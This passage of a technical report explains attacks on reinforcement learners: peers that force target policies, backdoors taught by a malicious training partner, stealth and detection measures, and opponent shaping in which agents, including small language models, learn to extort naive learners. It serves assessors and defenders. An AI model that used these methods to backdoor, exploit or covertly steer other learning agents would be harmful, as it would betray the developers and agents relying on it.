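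The problem becomes easy in one important class of games, where the peer affects the victim's rewards but not its movement between states, and a victim following the target policy keeps visiting every state. How often the victim visits each state then does not depend on the peer, so standard convex optimisation can find the optimal attack efficiently. A linear program finds the largest margin by which any peer could make the target win. An attack exists exactly when that margin is at least ε, so this is the case in which an assessor can clear a peer. The test resembles Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' test for bounded reward poisoning.

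For the same class of games, there is also an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack. It comes from mixing two policies, the peer's default and the policy that achieves the largest margin. The attacker puts just enough weight β on the second policy to force the target. For each possible departure from the target, let A be how far the default peer falls short of the required margin per visit, and let B be how far the strongest policy exceeds it. Then:

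β = the largest value of A / (A + B), and Cost ≤ 2 × β × (number of states)^(1/k)

In the matching game, the peer's strongest policy is to flip a fair coin. With r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the default peer falls short by 0.4, because the learner does 0.3 better by playing a than by doing nothing, when it should do 0.1 worse. The fair coin exceeds the required margin by 0.1, so β is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If the peer follows the coin 80% of the time and its default 20% of the time, it plays a with probability 0.6, which is the smallest change from the default that works. The formula gives 1.6, twice the actual size of that change, because it assumes the strongest policy differs from the default as much as possible.

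### Two ways to search for an attack

For games small enough to write out as a table, Mohammadi and colleagues use conservative policy search. Each step assumes, as in the easy case above, that the peer doesn't affect how often the victim visits each state, and finds the peer policy with the best trade-off between low cost and a sufficient margin. The search allows only a small change to each action probability, so that the visit frequencies stay roughly right, then recalculates them and repeats. It returns the lowest-cost policy it has found that actually forces the target.

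This method requires a complete model of the game's rewards and transitions. The developer of a training environment will often have one, so an assessor can run the same search. Finding an attack shows that one is possible, but there may still be one if the search finds nothing, because it can miss solutions.

For games too large to represent in a table, alternating policy updates trains two neural networks, one for the peer and one for a simulated victim. The simulated victim learns to maximise its reward against the current peer. The peer then learns to narrow the gap between the simulated victim's reward and the reward the target policy would get in its place, while a penalty keeps the peer close to its default behaviour. A weight, λ, sets the importance of the attack relative to the penalty.

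The simulated victim trains for five times as many episodes as the peer in each round, so that the peer trains against something close to a best response. The method does not enforce a margin, so a finished run does not guarantee that the peer can force the chosen policy. That has to be tested by training a fresh victim against the peer.

### What the experiments found

The original tests of conservative policy search used Navigation and a warehouse game. In Navigation, the default peer always goes left, and the target policy is for the victim to always go right. The position bonuses make this target harder to force. Three positions form a loop, and one of them pays a bonus of 50. The target requires the victim to leave the loop by going right, but the victim can return towards the bonus by going left. In the position just before the bonus, the peer alone controls the direction, and going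 right leads to the bonus. A peer that goes right everywhere therefore gives the victim more incentive to stay in the loop.

In the warehouse game, the victim decides how many items to buy and the peer sets the demand. The warehouse holds up to nine items. By default, demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9, and the target policy is to top up the stock to seven. A victim that follows this policy never has eight or nine items again, so its choices at those stock levels don't count.

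Mohammadi and colleagues compared their full search with a version that ignored cost, a version with no limit on the size of each change, and a hand-written attack that always went right in Navigation and always demanded seven items in the warehouse. The full search found lower-cost attacks than the alternatives. Large changes made the search erratic, especially in the warehouse. These runs involved no randomness, so there were no repeated seeds to average over.

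Even the lowest-cost attacks on Navigation changed the peer's behaviour a great deal. Mohammadi and colleagues plot their costs on a scale that starts at 10. They don't state k, but it is presumably 1, since with k = 2 the standard formula could never give more than 6. If k is 1, a cost of 10 means that the peer moves right about 56% of the time, averaged over the nine positions. By default it never moves right, so anyone who knew the default would notice the change.

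They also varied two things that a real attacker might not control: how sloppy the victim is (ε) and how much of the peer's behaviour the attacker controls, with the peer following its default the rest of the time. As ε rose, either the attack cost rose or the search found no attack. Less control over the peer made the target harder to force. In the matching game, for example, an attacker who controls a share c of the peer's moves can't bring p below 1 − c, so it needs c to be at least 1 − r + ε. With ε = 0.1, that is 40% of the moves when r = 0.7 but only 15% when r = 0.95, where the target is nearly as good for the victim as its normal policy.

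Although the problem is NP-hard, the searches were quick at this size. On a laptop, 200 rounds took about 8 seconds for Navigation and about 90 seconds for the warehouse.

The main tests of alternating policy updates used one- and two-dimensional versions of a game called Push, in which the victim earns more reward the closer it gets to a goal. The target policy is to stop short of the goal. In the one-dimensional version, the agents move along a line and the victim can't get past the peer. In the two-dimensional version, the victim can walk around the peer but is penalized for getting too close to it. For each setting, Mohammadi and colleagues trained five attackers from different random seeds, then trained five new victims against each one. They reported 95% confidence intervals over the 25 pairs. The intervals may be too narrow, because victims that share an attacker are not independent.

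With a large enough λ, the full method came closer to forcing the target than a peer that moved at random or one that followed a simple hand-written rule. It usually had a lower attack cost too, except on the line, where a peer that walked to the target position and stood in the way had about the same cost.

In a simplified version of the method, the attacker practised against a simulated victim with fixed, random behaviour. This did about as well as the full method in two dimensions, but worse on the line. An attacker may therefore sometimes not need a good model of how the victim learns. In Navigation, there was no clear difference between any of the methods, including a peer that moved at random.

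The victims didn't copy the target exactly. On the line, the plotted gap between the victim's action probabilities and the target's started at about 0.4 out of a possible 2, which means the victim took the target's action about 80% of the time. In two dimensions the gap was larger, at roughly 1.2 or more, but victims attacked by the full method still stayed almost exactly as far from the goal as the target policy would have. An assessor should therefore compare where the suspect and target policies lead, as well as their individual actions.

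Raising the penalty for getting close to the peer made the attacks in two dimensions succeed more often and with less effort. A peer can force more on the victim when it has more influence over the victim's reward.

Training one attacker took 35 to 38 minutes on a single graphics processor, and training a victim took about 8 minutes. These are tiny learners, so the times are little help in estimating how much compute it would take to attack a large one.

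All of the Push measurements come from games with the attacker still present. The victim's policy stays the same when the attacker leaves, but the victim may then reach states it rarely saw in training. A victim that learned to stop because a peer was blocking it might walk on when the way is clear. The experiments show that a peer can shape what a victim learns, but they don't measure how much harm remains when the victim plays with an ordinary partner.

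### Learners and attackers outside the model

The theory covers one peer, whose policy stays fixed throughout training, and one victim, which learns a nearly best response to that policy. If there are more learners, they also respond to one another. Mohammadi and colleagues expect this to make attacks harder to compute, but an attacker might be able to change the peer's behaviour less by exploiting conflicts between the other agents.

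Real learners don't always get close to a best response. In Garrido-Merchán's cooperative game, two independent learners ended up with a payoff of 4 when 10 was available. Such a learner might adopt a harmful policy that no peer could force on a better learner. It might also fail to learn the target policy even when the attack should work in theory. An assessor who knows which learning algorithm the victim used can get better evidence by training copies of the victim with the suspect peer.

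The assumption of a fixed peer matters most when the theory implies that an attack is impossible. In the matching game with r = 0.4, no fixed p makes doing nothing the best action. But suppose the peer watches the victim, plays b while the victim favours a, and switches to a when the victim favours b. The victim keeps earning 0, and its estimates for both actions can fall below 0.4. It then does nothing, at least until further exploration raises one of the estimates. If training stops before then, the victim keeps a policy that is impossible to force under the fixed-peer theory.

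## How ordinary play can teach a backdoor

A peer that reacts to the victim can also teach it through rewards. In the matching game where doing nothing earns 0.4, suppose the peer flips a coin to choose its move in the first round. If the victim does nothing, the peer plays a in the next round; otherwise, it flips the coin again. With γ = 0.9, doing nothing and then playing a is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 over the two rounds, while guessing in both rounds is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The peer in effect rewards the victim for doing nothing, using only legal moves.

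Liu and colleagues use this kind of reward to implant a backdoor in a supply-chain attack first posted in May 2025 and published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The attacker supplies an agent that a developer downloads as a training partner, or that comes built into a training environment. This partner rewards the victim for a chosen target action only after showing a trigger, so the victim learns to take that action after the trigger and to play normally the rest of the time. After training, anyone who controls one of the victim's opponents can activate the backdoor by playing the trigger. BackdooRL, by Wang and colleagues, instead required control of the victim's whole training process.

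### Four modes of play

The malicious partner switches between four modes:

1. It plays to win. This makes it a useful opponent and gives the victim ordinary experience to learn from.
2. It shows the trigger, a preset sequence of its own legal moves.
3. It watches how the victim responds.
4. If the victim took the target action, it concedes some reward, for example by letting the victim score. Otherwise it goes back to playing to win.

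The third mode is difficult in a video game because the partner sees the screen but not which button the victim pressed. Liu and colleagues therefore give the partner a detector that infers the victim's action from the partner's observations.

The attack teaches the response more strongly when the partner shows the trigger more often or gives away more reward for a correct response, but either change also distorts more of the victim's training. Liu and colleagues report their results by injection rate, the share of the victim's training data that the attack corrupts.

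### Why the victim learns to obey

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the victim gains. Suppose the game is a series of rallies, each worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser, and the two players are evenly matched. The target action is a bad move, so a victim that makes it against a serious opponent wins only 40% of rallies. If the partner is throwing the rally, the victim wins 90% of the time after the bad move and 95% after a sensible one. The victim's average reward for the rally is then:

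| After the trigger, the victim | Partner throws the rally | Partner plays on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| takes the target action | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| does something else | 0.9 | 0 |

In either column, the victim does better by ignoring the trigger. It obeys because its own action influences which column it ends up in. Suppose the detector recognises the target action 80% of the time and wrongly reports it 10% of the time. Then:

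value of obeying = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−0.2) = 0.60

value of ignoring = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.09

A learner that maximises reward will obey the trigger. After training, an opponent shows the trigger and then continues playing, so obeying is worth −0.2 to the learner, while ignoring the trigger would be worth 0. The learner no longer updates its policy, so it keeps making the bad move.

The detector can make many mistakes, as long as it reports the target action much more often when the victim has taken it than when it hasn't. If it recognised the action 50% of the time and wrongly reported it 40% of the time, obeying the trigger would be worth 0.30 and ignoring it 0.36, so the victim would learn to ignore it. An assessor judging whether a suspect partner could have taught a particular response should therefore consider how visible that response is. A punch is easy to see, but choosing not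 to move may look the same as several other actions, especially if the victim is already against a wall.

The victim also has to take the target action a few times by chance before it can learn that the action is rewarded, but even a low injection rate can give it many chances to do so. In the video game Boxing, which Liu and colleagues used, a match lasts about 1,200 steps and each player has 18 actions, according to the Farama Foundation's *Boxing*, a guide to a widely used version of the game. An injection rate of 3% corrupts about 36 steps per match. If each lesson takes four steps (another invented number), the victim gets nine lessons per match. A beginner that acts at random takes the target action about once in 18 lessons, or once every two matches. Over 1,000 matches, it receives about 500 rewards even if it never improves, and the rewards come much faster once it starts to favour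 the action.

Another attack gets the same result through punishment. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a malicious simulator that can neither see nor change the victim's rewards. It marks some of the victim's observations with a trigger. If the victim then fails to take the target action, the simulator temporarily replaces its actions with random ones, which lowers its reward in almost any task. If the victim takes the target action, the simulator continues as though the trigger had never appeared. They proved that under these rules a policy can be optimal only if it both takes the target action when the trigger appears and performs well without the trigger.

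That proof depends on powers that a training partner lacks. The simulator can swap the victim's bad move for a good one, so the victim loses nothing by obeying during training. A partner in a game has to let the bad move stand and then compensate the victim as far as the rules allow. In Pong, for example, a player who is slow to serve loses a point, but the Farama Foundation's *Pong* guide lists no matching gain for the opponent. The partner therefore can't compensate the victim by stalling and has to let the ball past.

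### How well the backdoor took hold

Liu and colleagues tested three two-player Atari games. In Pong, the players hit a ball back and forth. In Boxing, they score by landing punches. In Surround, each player leaves a trail of walls and loses a point by running into one.

The victims learned with one of two standard algorithms, DQN or PPO. DQN estimates the return from each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate, while PPO adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly, in small steps. Each victim's neural network was either a convolutional network (CNN), which reacts to the images it is given, or a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which also carries information forward from earlier steps.

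At an injection rate of 3%, the share of triggers that produced the target action ranged from about 31% to 91%, depending on the game, algorithm and network. In the published abstract, Liu and colleagues report only the peak success rate, which is above 90%. The whole range matters when assessing a particular training run, because at the lower end the trigger fails about two times out of three.

These rates also need a baseline, because a clean victim will sometimes take the target action anyway. A player choosing at random would take it about 6% of the time in Boxing, which has 18 actions, and 17% of the time in Pong, which has six. A trained player's baseline could be higher, because it may favour that action when it helps in the game. The best comparison is with a clean victim that faces the same trigger in similar positions.

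The largest reported damage was in Boxing, where the average return of a PPO victim with an LSTM fell 84%, from 82.6 to 13.1, at a trigger proportion of 30%. The trigger proportion is roughly the share of play in which the opponent shows the trigger. A return in Boxing is the victim's points minus its opponent's, with 1 point for a long jab and 2 for a close punch, so the victim still outscored its opponent on average, but by much less.

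The victim's score falls more than one might expect from triggers in about 30% of play. One likely reason is that a bad move in Boxing can leave the victim out of position for the moves that follow. The opponent also fights less well while performing the trigger's preset sequence, which, if anything, should have raised the victim's score. But strange behaviour can also confuse a clean agent, as the penalty shootouts in *Adversarial Policies* showed, so an assessor should still test the trigger against a clean victim before attributing the whole fall to a backdoor.

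A training partner needs to corrupt much more data than an attacker who can edit rewards. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) implanted backdoors by corrupting as little as 0.025% of the training data, using an attacker who could access the training process and modify rewards. An injection rate of 3% is 120 times that. The games and victims differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much the extra access helps.

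### Why memory and close contact help the attacker

A victim can learn a trigger made up of several moves more easily if it remembers them. These triggers can last tens or hundreds of steps, according to *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for searching trained agents for them. A network without memory can respond only to its current input. Developers often give a CNN several recent frames at once, which is enough for a short trigger but not for a long one.

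The invented rally game shows what happens when a victim can't remember. Suppose the last move of the trigger produces a picture that also turns up in ordinary play, and the victim can't tell the two situations apart. It then has to choose one response for both. If a share m of these pictures come from real triggers, the two choices are worth:

obeying = 0.60 × m − 0.20 × (1 − m)

ignoring = 0.09 × m

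The victim learns the backdoor only when m is above about 28%, because only then is obeying the better choice. But it then makes the bad move in ordinary play too, which lowers its normal score and makes the attack easier to notice. A victim with memory can tell the attack from ordinary play, so the attacker can get a strong backdoor while lowering the normal score less.

Memory alone doesn't make an agent unsafe. Many tasks require it, so removing it to block this attack would often make the agent worse.

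Close interaction helps during training because the partner can reward the victim sooner. A boxer standing next to the victim can drop its guard and concede a point within a few steps. In Pong, the ball has to travel back to the partner before the partner can miss it, and the victim makes many other moves in the meantime. Discounting reduces the value of a delayed reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.95 after five steps and 0.61 after 50. The delay also makes it harder for the victim to work out which of its moves earned the reward.

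At deployment, the learned response does more harm when players are in close contact. A boxer who makes the wrong move within reach of an opponent can be hit at once, while a Pong player who does so when the ball is at the far end may have time to recover, unless the opponent repeats the trigger or times it well. The results could also differ between games for other reasons, such as the number of actions and the accuracy of the detector, and three games are too few to separate these causes.

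### Teammates, extra players and continuous actions

Liu and colleagues also extended the attack beyond two-player Atari duels. To include more players and cooperation, they used Volleyball Pong, a game for two teams of two. According to the Farama Foundation's *Volleyball Pong* guide, a point is worth 1 to the scoring team and −1 to the other.

Extra players make it harder for the partner to reward the victim reliably. If the partner is on the opposing team and deliberately misses the ball, its own teammate may save the point. If the victim's team does score, the victim's teammate is also rewarded for whatever it was doing.

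When the partner is on the victim's team, it can't reward the victim by losing, because they lose together. It has to make the team do better after the target action than after other responses. It could play below its best most of the time and improve after the target action, or play badly after any other response. Either way, the partner plays less well overall, which makes it less appealing to developers. Assessors of a cooperative run should therefore check whether a teammate's quality of play depends on what the victim has just done.

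When actions are continuous, such as how hard to push, rather than chosen from a fixed list, an agent will almost never produce exactly the action the attacker wants. The attacker has to accept any action that is close enough, so Rathbun and colleagues measure success in such tasks by the distance between the agent's action and the target action.

Liu and colleagues tested continuous actions in Simple Push, a game in which one agent tries to get close to a landmark and its adversary tries to keep it away (Farama Foundation, *Simple Push*). Without any trigger, the victim's return fell from −24.4 to −42.7. Rewards in this game depend on distances, so they have no natural zero point and a percentage change would mean little. But a drop of 18.3 is a large side effect for an attack meant to stay hidden.

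### Whether anyone would notice

The attack also worsened normal play in Pong. Without the trigger, a PPO victim with a CNN averaged a return of 18.9 with no attack, 15.3 at an injection rate of 3% and 12.2 at 5%. Each point in Pong changes the return by 1, so the return is roughly the victim's winning margin. The table converts the returns into scores, assuming the victim wins a full game to 21 and ignoring penalties for slow serves.

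| Injection rate | Average return without the trigger | Equivalent score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 18.9 | 21 to 2.1 |
| 3% | 15.3 | 21 to 5.7 |
| 5% | 12.2 | 21 to 8.8 |

At 3%, the victim gives up nearly three times as many points as a clean victim, and at 5% about four times as many. It still wins comfortably, so a developer who only checks whether it wins would see nothing wrong, though one with a clean run for comparison could well notice the difference.

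Liu and colleagues reply that the training curves stay within plausible variation. Reinforcement learning runs do vary a good deal with their random seed, so a developer with a single curve that levels off at 15.3 cannot know that it should have reached 18.9. The reply is convincing in that case, but much less so when the developer can repeat the run, because averaging over several runs reduces random variation without removing the effect of the attack.

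The number of runs needed depends on how much returns vary between seeds. If their standard deviation were 1.5 points, three runs with the suspect partner and three with a clean one would put the gap of 3.6 points at almost three standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence that the partners differ. If the standard deviation were 4 points, equally strong evidence would take about 21 runs with each partner.

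Liu and colleagues could compare results with and without the attack while keeping everything else the same. A developer usually can't, because they have no clean copy of the suspect partner. Training with a different partner may change the score simply because that partner is stronger or weaker. The developer can reduce this problem by using several trusted partners and testing every resulting agent against the same frozen opponents. A low score would still only be a reason to look further, since an innocent but poor partner could also produce one.

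A victim's training score can also be misleading, because it includes points that the partner gave away. A developer who watches only that score may miss some of the damage that a test against another opponent would show.

The evidence for stealth is weaker than the evidence that the attack works. Liu and colleagues' table of stealth measures covers only an injection rate of 1%, while their headline success rate of 91% comes from a rate of 3%. The table therefore doesn't show that the attack is as hard to detect at 3% as at 1%. Even at 1%, the attack left traces in Surround, where episode length and training loss (a measure of the network's error) differed from those in clean runs.

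A difference in episode length would make sense in Surround. Players score when their opponent runs into a wall, according to the Farama Foundation's *Surround* guide, and MobyGames describes a game as a race to ten points. A partner has to crash to concede a point, which ends a round that might have lasted longer. Episode length has more room to change than score, which may be a poor measure on its own because returns must be between −10 and 10 and a strong victim will be near the top of that range with or without an attack.

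A backdoor may also leave traces in the victim's action probabilities. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *BehaviorGuard* that backdooring a policy always shifts these probabilities somewhat, even when the trigger is absent, because the network has to learn two conflicting tasks. They measure how many standard deviations each action's probability lies from its average in clean play, then combine the results into a score. In the Atari game Breakout, TrojDRL victims' scores were more spread out than those of clean agents, while in simulated humanoid sumo wrestling, BackdooRL victims' scores were unusually concentrated.

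So the shift goes in different directions in different settings, and an assessor needs clean play from a comparable agent to know what is normal. Both of those attacks also give the attacker much more control over training than a partner has. A victim that learned its backdoor by pursuing reward might not show the same pattern as one that learned it by imitation. Yu and colleagues' finding is a good reason to check a victim's action probabilities, but it would be risky to clear the victim because those probabilities look normal.

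The fall in untriggered return in Pong has at least two possible causes. The victim may be taking the target action in positions that resemble the trigger, as the memoryless victim did in the calculation above. Or, by training with a partner that concedes, it may have learned habits that fail against an opponent that doesn't. An assessor could distinguish these by looking at what the victim does just before it loses a point. If the target action is unusually common then, the backdoor is probably activating in ordinary play. If the extra losses come from many kinds of mistakes, habits learned from the conceding partner are the better explanation.

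### What the attacker has to get past the developer

An ordinary downloaded agent is mostly a file of network weights that turns observations into actions. Liu and colleagues' partner also needs code that tracks reward, runs the detector and switches modes. A developer who reads that code might ask why an opponent tracks the other player's reward. A developer who loads only the weights and runs them with their own code would omit that logic.

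An attacker might get around this limit by training a single network to imitate all four modes, as BackdooRL did with two policies, which would leave no suspicious code to find. That network would have to keep track of its place in the sequence as well as play the game, and it would probably make more mistakes than explicit logic. Extra code is also much less conspicuous when the partner comes built into an environment, since environments already contain a lot of code that tracks scores and controls opponents.

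The partner must also supply enough of the victim's experience. If a developer trains with ten partners equally often and only one is malicious, that partner has to corrupt 30% of the data from its own matches to reach 3% overall, which would make its play visibly odd. A developer who uses one downloaded partner for the whole run is much more exposed.

Finally, the attacker must know which game the victim will play and choose a target action that will do harm there. It must also enter an opponent in a match against the trained victim, or get someone else's agent to play the trigger. This is easy if the victim plays on a public server, where anyone can enter an opponent, but much harder if the developer keeps the agent in-house. In that case, the most noticeable result of the attack may be the drop in the victim's score in ordinary play.

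## Agents that learn to steer how others learn

In Liu and colleagues' work, an attacker chose the harm in advance and used a malicious partner to cause it. A co-learner can also be harmed when nobody intends it. If an agent's training counts the rewards it collects after its partner has updated, the agent can learn behaviour that influences the partner's learning and so brings the agent more reward later. Researchers call this opponent shaping and developed it largely to help self-interested agents cooperate, but the same methods can teach one agent to exploit another.

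Most of the experiments use the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In the earlier studies, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting always earns a higher reward in the current round, so two naive learners usually end up defecting in every round.

### Looking one update ahead

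Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the method known as LOLA. A naive learner adjusts its policy parameters θ1 to raise its return V1(θ1, θ2), where θ2 stands for its partner's parameters. A LOLA agent tries to raise V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2) instead, where Δθ2 is the update it expects the partner to make next. This adds one term to the direction in which it adjusts its policy:

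naive learner: ∂V1/∂θ1

LOLA: ∂V1/∂θ1 + η × ∂V1/∂θ2 × ∂²V2/∂θ1∂θ2

Here η is the partner's step size. The factor ∂V1/∂θ2 measures how much agent 1 gains when the partner's policy shifts, and the last factor measures how agent 1's policy affects what the partner learns.

A simplified example shows why the extra term matters. With the payoffs above, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability k after the partner cooperates, and otherwise defects. The partner cooperates with probability q. Raising k reduces agent 1's payoff at a rate of q per round, so a naive learner keeps k as low as possible. But cooperating changes the partner's payoff by 2k − 1, so a higher k makes the partner learn to cooperate more. With q = 0.1, k = 0 and η = 0.1, the naive direction is −0.1 and the extra term is 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4. Their sum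 is positive, so the LOLA agent raises k.

Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, while two naive learners averaged −1.98. The LOLA agents mostly played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that this result surprised the researchers. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than the two naive learners had, but the LOLA agent gained more.

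LOLA needs the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them from its behaviour. It also assumes that the partner is naive, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as though it can shape the other without having to adapt itself. This can lead to heavy losses in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each loses 100 if neither swerves. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in this game, though neither was rewarded for hurting the other.

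### Turning each episode into a single step

LOLA looks only one update ahead. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, covers many updates by treating the whole training process as a larger game, or meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is a full episode of the ordinary game. The shaper chooses its policy for that episode and receives the episode's return as its reward. The partner updates between steps. The shaper uses ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise its total reward over 100 episodes. It doesn't need a model of how the partner learns, and its reward doesn't include the partner's results.

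Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisers, PPO and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered networks. They headlined whichever did better. Their results against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma were:

| Naive learner's partner | Partner's average | Naive learner's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
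| M-FOS, trained with a genetic algorithm | −0.745 | −1.69 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | −0.51 | −2.14 |

Against the PPO version of M-FOS, the naive learner averaged less than −2, which is worse than it could have done by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between outright defection and a policy that still gave the learner some reason to cooperate. The learner's small updates lagged behind these switches. Against the genetic-algorithm version, the learner did better than it would have against another naive learner, so a reward-seeking shaper doesn't always leave its partner worse off.

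Faster learning gives only partial protection. Lu and colleagues also tried a partner that had access to M-FOS's next policy and could compute a near-best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71 by learning extortion, which William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortion strategy makes cooperation the partner's best response but keeps most of the gains.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) simplified M-FOS, which uses one network to choose a policy and another to play it. The new method, Shaper, uses a single network with a memory that carries over between episodes, so it can track both the moves in the current episode and how the partner has changed since earlier ones. In a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds, Shaper averaged −0.1 and the naive learner −2.8, close to the worst possible score of −3.

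The same method helped both players in a more complicated game, where agents move around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix each has collected determines how it plays when they meet. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each per episode, while Shaper earned 22.44 and its naive partner 21.49. Shaper influenced what its partner learned by picking up almost all the coins early on, especially the defect coins. This left the partner with mostly cooperate coins to collect, and it was rewarded for using them. In a simpler coin game, Khan and colleagues found that a shaper could stop its partner learning just by reaching every coin first, so they also checked that learners could still improve against an opponent that was strong but did not shape them.

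### Shaping between language models

Language models can also learn to steer how others learn. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents built on gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from 2024. In each round, a model reads a description of the game and the last pair of moves, then answers with a single token, such as C or D. Each trial consists of five episodes of 20 rounds, with five games running in parallel.

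Both agents train with PPO. The naive learner updates after each episode to maximise its reward in that episode. The shaper uses a method called ShapeLLM. It updates only at the end of each trial, to maximise its reward over all 100 rounds. Its prompt includes a running count of how often each pair of moves has occurred.

Their version of the prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, but a player who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A player who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare. The last game in the table is a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper, but not the learner, gets 6 for mutual cooperation.

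| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner with the shaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

These are averages per round from 100 games played after training, over five random seeds for each shaping experiment. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the two averages are possible only if, in about 97% of rounds, the shaper defected while the learner cooperated. The learner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero.

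The result held when Garcia Segura and colleagues tried learners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, with the shaper averaging at least 3.95 against each. They also gave one of two naive learners a count of the moves so far in the episode, without training it across its partner's updates. Both players still earned 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the exploitation.

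The matching pennies result calls for more caution. At the usual learning rate, naive learners settled into predictable play, so Garcia Segura and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth for this game. The lower rate made the comparison between naive learners more sensible, but it may also have made the learner slower to escape a shaper that had learned its pattern.

They tested each learner only with the shaper it had trained with, so the results don't show how much that training would hurt the learner with other partners. The learner's policy depends on the last pair of moves, and by the end of training it had mostly seen its partner defect while it cooperated. A partner that always defects would keep producing that situation, so the learner would probably keep cooperating and earn almost nothing. A cooperative partner would produce situations the learner had rarely seen late in training, so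 its response is hard to predict. They also didn't test a trained shaper on a new learner, which Khan and colleagues did. The model was small and couldn't reason before answering or talk to its partner.

An agent can steer a language model without changing its weights, because the model adapts to what it reads in its context. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* with small sequence models, which use the history of a game to predict what comes next. They trained one agent against many fixed strategies until it could work out a good response within a single 100-round game. Then they froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting how it adapted during the game. The effect on the frozen agent should disappear once its context is cleared, unless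 someone later trains it on the record of those games.

### Which learners can resist

Game theorists have studied a similar problem, in which one player tries to profit from another's learning algorithm. The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn per round by committing to one strategy, possibly a random mix of actions, when the other player gives its best response. Mohammadi and colleagues' fixed peer is much like the player who commits, except that its goal is to make the victim adopt a particular policy rather than to earn a high reward.

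A learner has no regret if, over a long run, no single action would have earned it noticeably more per round than the actions it took. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that, under mild assumptions, a player can earn approximately its Stackelberg value against any such learner. The player can't earn more than that if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total, or if the learner has only two actions. With three actions, however, the player can exploit many standard algorithms, which nearly always choose the action with the best record so far.

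They proved this with the following game, where each cell gives the exploiting player's payoff and then the learner's. The payoff of 0.1 stands in for any small positive number.

| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploiter plays top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Exploiter plays bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter's Stackelberg value is 0. But suppose it plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for another 500, against a learner that can see what every action would have paid. Leaving aside the first few rounds, the game goes like this:

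1. During the first 500 rounds, left has the best record, so the learner plays left. By the end, left's total is 50, middle's is −500 and right's is 0.
2. When the exploiter switches to bottom, left loses 1 per round. After 50 rounds its total has fallen to 0, and the learner switches to right.
3. Middle now pays the learner 1 per round, but its total is still about −450. It doesn't catch up with right until the last round, so the learner plays right for the remaining 450 rounds.

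The exploiter earns 2 in each of those 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. The learner earns about 0 in total. It has no regret, because no single action would have done better over all 1,000 rounds, even though playing middle in the last 450 rounds would have earned it 450.

A stricter standard, called no swap regret, rules this out. It requires the learner to do well within each group of rounds in which it chose the same action. The learner would therefore judge the action right only on the rounds in which it had played right, and in those rounds middle would have been better from the start. Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, no strategy can earn more than the Stackelberg value against such a learner. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that every learning algorithm without low swap regret is exploitable in some game.

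The best long-run approach against a learner with no swap regret is to play the Stackelberg strategy in every round, as *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) explains. This makes it safer for an assessor to consider only fixed peers. For example, no fixed peer can force the victim to do nothing in the matching game with r = 0.4. If the victim had no swap regret, the share of rounds in which it did nothing would therefore shrink towards zero, even if the peer kept changing its behaviour.

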